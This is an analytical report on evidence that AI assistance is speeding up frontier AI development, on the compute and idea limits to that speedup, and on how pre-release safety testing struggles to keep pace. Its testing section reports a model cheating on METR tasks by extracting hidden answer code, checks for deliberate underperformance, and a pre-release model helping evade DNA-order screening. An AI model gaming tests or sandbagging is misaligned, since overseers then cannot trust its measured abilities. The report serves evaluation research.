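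The estimate also assumes that neither training compute nor experiment compute has grown faster than before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If training compute had also started to grow twice as fast, software progress would only have had to double its pace, and labour would have had to speed up fourfold. If experiment compute were twice what its old trend would have provided, the necessary uplift would halve to 4.5x. AI can have a similar effect by making experiments more efficient, so that researchers can run more of them on the same machines.

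The derivation also assumes that a point on AECI always represents the same proportional gain in effective compute. For example, if developers have found an easy way to raise scores on agentic tasks, a doubling on the index could require much less than a doubling of real progress.

Other assumptions could make nine too low. In the formula, extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute without limit, but in practice researchers need machines to test their ideas. If compute limits progress more than the formula implies, the uplift has to be larger, and if the limit is tight enough, no uplift is sufficient. Ideas also get harder to find, which Cotra's 10x accounts for. Cotra expects the acceleration to compound, but whether it does depends on the same constraints.

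### OpenAI's pretraining record

The second major piece of evidence comes from OpenAI and covers only pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's base models predict text they have not seen. Pachocki wants developers to adopt this measure as a shared basis for safety standards, and thinks the urgency of such standards outweighs the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stands.

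The measure is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Averaging the negative logarithm of this probability over all N tokens in a text gives

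log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of each correct token)

Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A score of 0.99 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 37% (a geometric average), and 0.76 means about 47%. OpenAI's models became far more useful as this probability rose by only ten percentage points.

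*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of the data, covers 13 models tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase. It fits two straight lines to the models' loss, which meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

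The ratio is so large partly because the earlier rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. When the earlier rate is close to zero, small errors in it also change the ratio substantially. If the loss had actually been falling by 0.03 a year, the same recent data would give a ratio of about five.

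OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have introduced an error. Longer tokens tend to raise the loss per token because each contains more to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its figures understate the progress made before 2026 and overstate the acceleration. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

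OpenAI's data also do not show why the loss fell. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. Without that plot, the data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining sped up, but not that AI systems doing research caused it.

### Why seven times and 1.9 times are not comparable

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic use different baselines, so they don't show that OpenAI is accelerating almost four times as much as Anthropic. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with a period that began in March 2024, while the OpenAI baseline runs from 2022 to early 2026 and includes the long stretch when pretraining hardly improved.

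AECI and log-perplexity also measure different parts of the process. AECI scores finished models, after developers have trained them to reason and use tools, while log-perplexity leaves out everything after pretraining. A sevenfold speedup in pretraining can therefore mean less than a twofold speedup overall. To use invented numbers, if pretraining used to supply one unit of progress a year and everything else supplied six, making pretraining seven times as fast while the rest stayed the same would raise the total from seven units a year to thirteen, an overall acceleration of 1.86x.

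The result depends heavily on pretraining's share of progress. If pretraining used to supply half of all progress, the same change would make total progress four times as fast. Some evidence about that share comes from *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, in which Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Capability at a fixed base-model perplexity rose 52% as fast as the frontier of such models (confidence interval 35% to 75%), so about half of their progress did not show up in the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to closed models. At OpenAI, where the loss was nearly flat before 2026, the share that did not show up was probably larger.

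Nor does an equal drop in loss always represent an equal amount of progress. Loss usually follows a curve of roughly this form:

loss = floor + A / (effective pretraining compute)^α

The loss has a floor because some text is impossible to predict, and researchers fit the constants A and α to data. As the loss gets closer to the floor, each further drop of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute. With made-up values of 0.4 for the floor and 0.1 for α, going from 0.91 to 0.89 takes about 1.5 times the effective compute, while going from 0.80 to 0.78 takes almost 1.7 times. The sevenfold acceleration in loss would then be an even larger acceleration in effective pretraining compute, but OpenAI has not published the constants needed to calculate how much larger.

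The two findings still loosely support each other. Two leading developers each sped up at some point between late 2025 and early 2026, on measures that have little in common, so a flaw in Anthropic's benchmarks could not have lowered the loss on OpenAI's code.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Besides AI help, the most obvious explanation for faster progress is larger training runs. A developer that makes one unusually big run gets progress sooner, but then struggles to keep up the pace. METR saw Anthropic's training compute figures and rejected faster compute growth as the cause there. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among the findings METR was confident about. Larger runs could still explain OpenAI's progress, because OpenAI has not published the training compute behind its loss figures.

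Anthropic's acceleration could also have been a single jump at Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's figures, AECI had been rising by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, putting it about five months ahead. *Over eight months of progress in two* converts the jump on the index into almost three doublings of the length of task a model can complete, from about 12 hours to 87. A jump this large can make a fitted line much steeper even if progress before and after it is no faster than usual.

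This was a reasonable reading of the public models, but it became much harder to defend once METR included later models that Anthropic had not released, because they continued the faster trend. Mowshowitz notes that these models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x. METR likewise thought they made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. The public can't test these models, though, and can see only where METR placed them on a chart.

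Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more agentic and coding tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on advanced mathematics. Anthropic trains its models heavily for coding, so they may be improving faster on AECI than on most other work. An earlier Epoch AI analysis gives some reason for this concern. Three of its four capability measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, but the fourth, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, did not. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that setting.

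Models that have learned to do well in the conditions developers train for are still more capable. Gains confined to those conditions may matter more here than their narrowness suggests, because AI research involves a lot of coding and models that code better can speed up work on the next generation. These gains are weaker evidence that models have improved as quickly at open-ended work, so METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

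Catching up with rivals could account for a good part of the 1.9x. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, and a low starting point makes the later rise look steeper. The figure drops to 1.4x when other developers' models are included, which fits with Anthropic having been behind and then closing the gap. Any speedup from catching up would be temporary, because it would end once Anthropic reached the front. But catching up does not explain why OpenAI's pretraining also sped up, and 1.4x is still an acceleration.

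A last possibility is that developers are scaling up new and expensive methods from a low base. Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that this produces fast progress until the methods become too expensive to keep scaling at the same rate. Popst also notes that capability on Epoch's index began to accelerate at least 18 months before AI coding tools were much help to researchers. AI assistance can't have caused that earlier acceleration. But METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes much of the faster progress that came with reasoning models. The rise since October 2025 is a further increase, and it came when AI was writing most of Anthropic's code. Some of the newer gains may still come from methods that will soon become too expensive to scale, and the index alone doesn't show which gains will last.

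## What limits how short the interval can get

If each generation speeds up research on the next, the interval between generations should keep shrinking until some limit stops it. Experiments need chips, good ideas get harder to find, large training runs take months, and new data centres take years to build. An earlier talk, *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, considered most of these limits and called none of them decisive. They can still slow progress a great deal, but researchers have only rough estimates of the quantities that determine how much.

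### Ideas that queue for chips

Even if AI lets a team design and code ten times as many experiments, the team still needs machines to run them. In the simple formula from the last section, where labour and experiment compute matter equally, ten times the labour on the same machines gives only about 3.2 times the software progress, and getting ten times the progress takes a hundred times the labour.

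A company can avoid the queue by giving its researchers more machines. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but experiments use a separate share of the machines. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt:

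software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and they keep the same machines, software progress speeds up 2.1 times. If the company also gives them four times the experiment compute, progress speeds up fourfold, and labour accounts for 55% of the speedup. With that split, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is 44%, rather than METR's figure of 80%.

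Tadepalli's argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do, and Anthropic has not published how much experiment compute it added. If extra chips were expensive or hard to get, the company would have added fewer, and AI labour would account for more of the speedup. Arguably, AI also caused the extra spending by making the machines more useful. Even so, the division between compute and AI labour matters for future speedups, because if a fourfold speedup takes four times the machines, a second one takes sixteen times the original number.

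Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests several ways to get more out of a fixed number of chips. Better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs. Developers can also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. With abundant AI labour, a company could catch design errors before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. Some improvements need little computation to test, such as better prompts or scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps).

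Together, these arguments make it unlikely that a chip shortage would stop progress altogether, but they are less convincing as a reason to expect no slowdown. Developers still need large trial runs, which take no less compute if models grow as fast as efficiency improves. Forethought accepts that progress would probably be slower with fixed hardware than with growing hardware, even if researchers found good workarounds.

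### Ideas that get harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Whether AI can outrun this depends on a number that Forethought calls r:

r = doublings of software efficiency per doubling of all research done so far

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, because it needs less than twice as much research, and more time if r is below 1, because it needs more than twice as much.

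Forethought illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, or two months, after which there are two researchers. If the second doubling takes three papers, they need only a month and a half. Suppose instead that the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen. Two researchers then need three months for the second, and four researchers need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling.

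In general, when the chips are fixed and AI does all the work:

length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table applies this to a first doubling that takes one month, which is Forethought's own starting point.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for all five (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 days | 487 days | 31 months |
| 0.7 | 41 days | 100 days | 10 months |
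| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 5 months |
| 2 | 22 days | 8 days | 2.8 months |
| 3 | 19 days | 5 days | 2.4 months |

A value below 1 might not give safety researchers much time. At 0.7, software still becomes 32 times as efficient in ten months before the slowdown becomes severe, and this happens when AI can already do all the research.

Forethought's most relevant data come from image recognition, where the central estimate of r is 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for four other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical constraint problems. Forethought's best guess for AI software in general is 1 to 4. This is higher than most of the direct estimates because those leave out gains from post-training and entirely new abilities. Each of these might double r, but both adjustments are informed guesses.

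Forethought then lowered its range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. The historical data come from years in which computing power grew quickly, so researchers could keep trying algorithms that only worked with more computing power than anyone had used before. With fixed chips, those easy ideas would run out. The final range has 1 in the middle, and in the table it covers times from under three months to more than two and a half years. The number of researchers is also a crude measure of how much research a field does. The estimates make runaway progress plausible, but they don't show that it is likely.

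The value of r can also fall, and it must eventually reach zero because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit just above human level, but the current approach to building models could stop producing improvements much sooner. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, raised this possibility in a podcast episode, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to 张's Chinese account of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill contrasted research that has a measurable target with open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target in advance.

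AI is already good at research with measurable results, such as making training code faster. O'Neill's example of more open-ended science is the move from training AI on games to training it to predict the next word of a text. If further progress requires another such change of direction and AI can't find one, faster experiments will yield less and less. O'Neill said that nobody yet knows whether AI can find one.

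### Training runs that take months

Training time seems to set a minimum interval between model generations, even for a developer with plenty of chips and ideas. Pretraining a frontier model can occupy large data centres for several months.

Developers partly choose that minimum, because a more efficient algorithm can produce a stronger model in the same time or an equally strong one in less time, and they can divide the gain between the two. Suppose an algorithm becomes ten times as efficient. If the developer uses the whole gain on strength, a 90-day run has ten times the effective compute. If the developer splits the gain evenly, the run shrinks by a factor of 3.16, to about 28 days, and still has 3.16 times the effective compute. Forethought's example splits a 30-fold gain into a run a third as long and a system with ten times the effective compute.

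If developers could repeat the even split, successive runs would take 90, 28, 9 and 3 days, or about 130 days in total. For this reason, Forethought thinks training time would delay runaway progress rather than prevent it. Faster progress would also make shorter runs more attractive, since a model that takes three months to train might be out of date when finished.

But the developer needs a new tenfold gain before each of these runs, and has less time to find each one. By the formula above, the search time shrinks that quickly only if r is about 2, the top of Forethought's range for fixed hardware. With a lower r, the developer has to accept smaller steps or wait longer. Trial runs and post-training also take time, and shortening the final run doesn't speed those up.

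A developer can also improve a model without pretraining it again. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single post-training improvement often raised performance in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. OpenAI made most of its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 this way. According to O'Neill, Cursor tests a new version of its coding model Composer on an internal benchmark every five hours and deploys it if it has improved.

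This approach also seems to have limits. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said on the same podcast that a base model eventually stops improving with further training, so developers have to return to pretraining. O'Neill described a related problem, catastrophic forgetting. After hundreds of small updates by methods such as supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, the model starts to lose general abilities it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning changes the model less, so it causes less forgetting but also adds little new knowledge.

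Even so, 张 reports that O'Neill, Millidge and the third guest, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, expected the time between new models to fall from about three months to a week, then a day and eventually an hour. Many of those models would be small updates. Pretraining time limits how often new base models appear much more than it limits how often models are released. Enough updates to one base model could amount to a new generation before the next base model is ready.

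### Data centres that take years

More chips would shorten both the queue for experiments and the wait for training, but larger orders take longer to fill. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A developer can rent small amounts of computing power within days, but the largest amounts depend on new power plants and chip factories.

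| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

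OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. Part of the argument is that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, and will probably fund it in stages, checking the returns before each one. If each stage takes longer to build, investors also wait longer to find out whether it was worthwhile.

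Lead times can be shorter than this. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while projects of that size typically take one to two years. Governments could speed up construction, companies could apply for permits before they have the money, and AI or robots might eventually help with the building. Epoch AI thought the effect could plausibly be only half as large, but still expected a slowdown.

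Slower hardware growth can offset much of the speedup from AI. In the invented example from the first section, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each tripled every year, and a generation took two years. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress but training compute stops growing, the interval is still two years, because the extra algorithmic progress only makes up for the lost growth in compute.

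Epoch AI thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by moving machines from other uses. If those machines come from research, researchers will have less compute for experiments, so the generation now in training might arrive on time but the next one might be late.

### How much a shortage of compute would matter

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled how slower growth in computing power would affect AI progress. They measured progress by how long a software task takes a human when an AI system has a 50% chance of completing it. From 2019 to 2025, this task length doubled about every seven months. In their model, if compute grows at half the rate, so does task length, and the doubling time becomes about fourteen months.

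The result depends on the assumption that experiment compute is the only thing that limits algorithmic progress. In the long run, efficiency then grows r times as fast as experiment compute, with r now measuring the returns to compute instead of labour. If training compute also grows at the same rate, g, then

growth of effective compute = g + r × g

Halving g halves both terms. AI help for researchers can't change this, because labour does not appear in the equation. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption rules out a software-only explosion from the start, so their result can't be evidence against one.

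Part of the model was tested on two families of open-weight language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with nearly the same methods at different scales. Task length rose with training compute at a similar rate across the models, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. However, the trend flattened somewhat at the high end, and the test covered only two families. It supports only the link between training compute and task length, and does not show that experiment compute is the sole limit on new algorithms.

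In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour to the model, which can change the outcome a great deal. Suppose labour and experiment compute matter equally, r is 1, and all inputs have been growing at the same rate. If compute growth then halves while AI doubles the growth rate of research labour, effective compute grows only 12.5% more slowly.

The forecasts used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend predicted. For an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years. Progress has since been faster than even the old trend predicted. By the conversion described in the last section, Mythos Preview could handle tasks of about 87 hours in April 2026, less than one doubling short of a working month.

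The projected slowdown in compute has not begun, so this early arrival does not test what a slowdown would do. It does make the compute-only model somewhat harder to defend. If Anthropic's training compute did not start to grow faster, the model can explain the acceleration only through faster growth in experiment compute, which Tadepalli thinks happened. If neither kind of compute grew faster, labour must also matter.

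A different calculation, using a modified version of a simulation called the AI Futures Model, estimates the effect of a tenfold cut in all the compute a developer uses for research, including experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. In the median case, progress is about six times slower than if compute stayed at its level before the cut, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

A developer whose compute is cut to a tenth slows down by less than tenfold, because it keeps its existing models and continues to find better algorithms. Progress slows tenfold at first and then partly recovers. The slowdown is still large because, with less compute, the developer needs more advanced software to reach the same capability, and such software is harder to find. When ideas run out quickly, the slowdown approaches tenfold.

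The simulation gives experiment compute far more weight than labour, based on a poll of AI researchers, so it can't show whether labour matters more than those researchers think. It also treats training as one continuous run that never restarts. A real developer that had to pretrain a new base model on a tenth of its machines would probably lose more time. If the estimate is roughly right, chips strongly limit progress but don't fully determine it, which is also relevant to proposals to cap compute deliberately.

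### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra notes that the human workforce is still growing at about its old rate. AI's uplift therefore has to keep rising to hold progress at twice the old pace. A single jump in uplift would speed up progress at first, but the speedup would gradually fade.

Cotra thinks a reasonable default is that uplift will keep rising, because more capable models can automate more of the research. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, within a year. A doubling in pace could lead there that soon if it compounds. Suppose a step that used to take a year now takes six months, and each later step takes half as long as the one before. The next steps would take three months, six weeks and three weeks, so any number of steps would fit within twelve months.

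The assumption of repeated halving is weak because METR's main public analysis compares only two periods. It can show that the pace changed once, but not that it will change again. Mowshowitz cites another extrapolation, by Benjamin Todd, from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. It projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that full automation will plausibly be near by the end of that year. But the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first, and a trend in the share of work can't show that in advance.

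METR looked for obstacles inside Anthropic and, Lorica reports, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is stronger evidence than an extrapolation, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Anthropic can also still add machines, so the finding doesn't rule out a severe compute shortage after that year, or one that Anthropic is avoiding only because it keeps buying chips.

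Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, that they disagreed mainly about a software-only feedback loop (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). In such a loop, AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data, and efficiency improves by many orders of magnitude before the gains run out. Ten years of progress might then happen in six months. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10% to 20% because he thought the evidence was too thin to justify a higher figure. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. Patel gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040.

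Erdil can accept that Anthropic's progress has doubled, because a doubling over one year with growing compute is far less than a feedback loop that continues through many orders of magnitude on fixed compute. Kokotajlo's prediction is about what happens once AI does all the research, so it is consistent with compute having helped so far. Another year of rising benchmark scores would therefore not settle the disagreement, because either more AI labour or more experiment compute could cause the rise.

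The most useful evidence would be how long each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes and how much AI labour and experiment compute it uses. If doubling times keep getting shorter after accounting for any extra compute, Cotra's extrapolation becomes much more credible. If they get shorter only when a developer adds machines, or start to lengthen as AI labour grows, Erdil's longer wait becomes more likely. The pattern would have to hold over several doublings, because r can start above 1 and then fall.

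This need not take many years. Forethought estimated in 2025 that software efficiency doubled about every six months. Doubling the overall pace of progress may require software to improve two and a half to three times as fast as that. If Anthropic's software now does, its efficiency doubles five or six times a year. Outsiders can't yet compare Anthropic's rate with Forethought's estimate, because the estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress are redacted.

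## What happens to safety testing when models arrive faster

The fourth claim in the chain is that safety work doesn't speed up as much as model development. Testing before release is a good place to check this, because testers and developers often publish when their work began and ended.

### The parts of an evaluation

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually complete timeline of testing before a release. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, got access on Monday 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings that Friday. With the separate safety filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests to help get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. Earlier pre-release models had refused all such requests. On 6 November OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report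 a week later, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

An evaluation like this has seven parts. Some can overlap, and AI can do much of the work in several of them.

| Part | When it can happen | How far AI can speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Before any work on the model itself | Hardly at all, since the developer decides |
| Building or updating tests | Before access, if testers can guess what they will need | Partly |
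| Drawing out the model's full ability | After access | Partly |
| Running long tasks | Many at once, given enough compute | Already automatic, but each run takes time |
| Analysing transcripts | As each run finishes | Largely, with people checking hard cases |
| Fixing problems | After the findings | Partly |
| Retesting | After the fix | Largely, if the tests already exist |

Testers' access to models varies widely. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. Other testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). They hit the cap quickly and can't run large evaluations before release, however many staff they have.

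Evaluators can start building tests early, but a new model may require experiments that nobody has prepared. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, did not formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

Testers also have to make sure a low score reflects the model's ability rather than the test setup. A model may fail because it had poor tools or too little computing power to work through the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress.

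Long tasks set a minimum time for testing. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network from 10 to 13 November, and the typical successful run took 15.4 hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Twelve consecutive runs of that length would take nearly eight days, so AISI presumably ran several at once. Running tests in parallel doesn't shorten any single run, and the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, typically needed 42.6 hours.

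AI can read the resulting transcripts much faster than people can. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. But someone still has to decide what the transcripts mean, and that decision can completely change the result. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

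METR estimated that Sol could complete tasks of about 11 hours with a 50% success rate, counting its cheating as failure. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated raised the estimate to 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR considered none of these estimates robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

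Fixes have to follow the first tests, and retesting has to follow the fixes. In SecureBio's timeline, the first findings took one working week, OpenAI's updated version took another, and the final report took a third. If AI halved the time for the first and third stages, the process would shrink from 15 working days to 10. Even if testing were instant, the five days in the middle would remain unless OpenAI could also make its changes faster.

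### How long testers get

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its newest models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts this with six months for GPT-4. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. In July 2026 testers told Axios that they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

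The published dates show a less consistent pattern. Most of the dates below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that Claude Opus 4.6 compiled and miclchen spot-checked, so individual entries may contain errors. The last row is from SecureBio.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's outside testers | About 2.5 months |
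| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, 4 weeks of access |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
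| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 15 working days to the final report |

The difference in testing time between GPT-4 and o3 is probably smaller than it sounds. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, but did not publish how long they had access to the model. METR had access to o3 for up to three weeks, although other testers may have had less time.

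Since 2024, these testing windows have varied from three working days to four weeks with no obvious trend, though many developers publish no dates, and testers with very short windows may be the ones missing from the list. METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024, more than a year before the acceleration at Anthropic, so AI-accelerated research can't explain the original drop. Competition is a likelier cause, since the Financial Times' sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

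Testers can also do less than they used to in a window of the same length. In a week, they can repeat a two-hour task dozens of times and examine the failures before deciding what to try next. If a typical run takes nearly two days, they can do perhaps three rounds of testing.

### A timetable for twenty working days

Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to miclchen, the Code's guidance considers a window of "at least 20 business days" appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators, calls the same period often necessary for substantially new systems. In the table above, only GPT-4o and GPT-5 clearly reach it. GPT-5 only just does, because METR got access exactly 20 working days before the release. METR's evaluation took three weeks.

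Suppose a developer gives testers the full 20 days, then allows five for fixes and five for retesting, roughly as in the second and third weeks of SecureBio's timeline. The whole process takes 30 working days, or six weeks if there are no public holidays. Testing for some of the 2026 models would then have had to start on these dates.

| Model and release date | Previous release | Gap in working days | Latest start for testing |
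|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | Mythos Preview, 7 April | 45 | 28 April, 3 weeks after the previous release |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July | 40 | 23 July, 2 weeks after |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 53 | 6 October, nearly 5 weeks after |
| Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 28 October | 15 | 7 October, 3 weeks before |

The process fits between releases in three of the four cases. The exception is Neon, a small step from Carbon that may not have needed a full evaluation. So the gaps between releases don't explain why testers often get only a week. Developers either give testers access late or don't want to hold back a finished model for six weeks.

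If the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra had been half as long, testing for Astra would have had to start two weeks before Sol's release. A developer could keep the six-week process at any pace of releases if it paid for enough testers to work on several models at once and let each finished model wait. But the wait would become harder to accept, because with a new model ready every four weeks, the developer would always be releasing one that its successor had already overtaken. Testers would also have to start on each model before finishing the last, so they would have less chance to learn from their mistakes.

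### Tests that models outgrow

More time to test a model is of limited use if the tests are too easy. AISI's cyber ranges show how quickly tests can become too easy. A range is a simulated network of computers and services with security flaws, which the model has to break into and move through without human help. AISI notes that its ranges have lacked the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected company.

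In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI found that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. These results were informative because they separated the two models and left room for improvement. A newer version of Mythos Preview soon succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in three of ten attempts.

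AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the model to find.

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two models had solved the Zero Energy range the first time AISI tested them on it. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeed in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never does. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

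Sol failed completely on a test that took five months to build, and Astra, released eight weeks later, succeeded completely. AISI now knows that Astra can break into a network like Zero Energy, but not how much harder a network would have to be to stop either version of it. AISI can still use the range to measure some progress, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically finished in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed and at 40% of the cost.

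The result also doesn't mean that these models could break into any real company, because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, the range had no active defenders, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Future ranges will need more of the protections that real companies have, so the ranges will probably take longer to build.

Test builders have to design tests for models that don't exist yet. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI measured the length of cyber task that models could complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend. At one doubling every 4.7 months, task length more than doubles during the five months it takes to build a cyber range.

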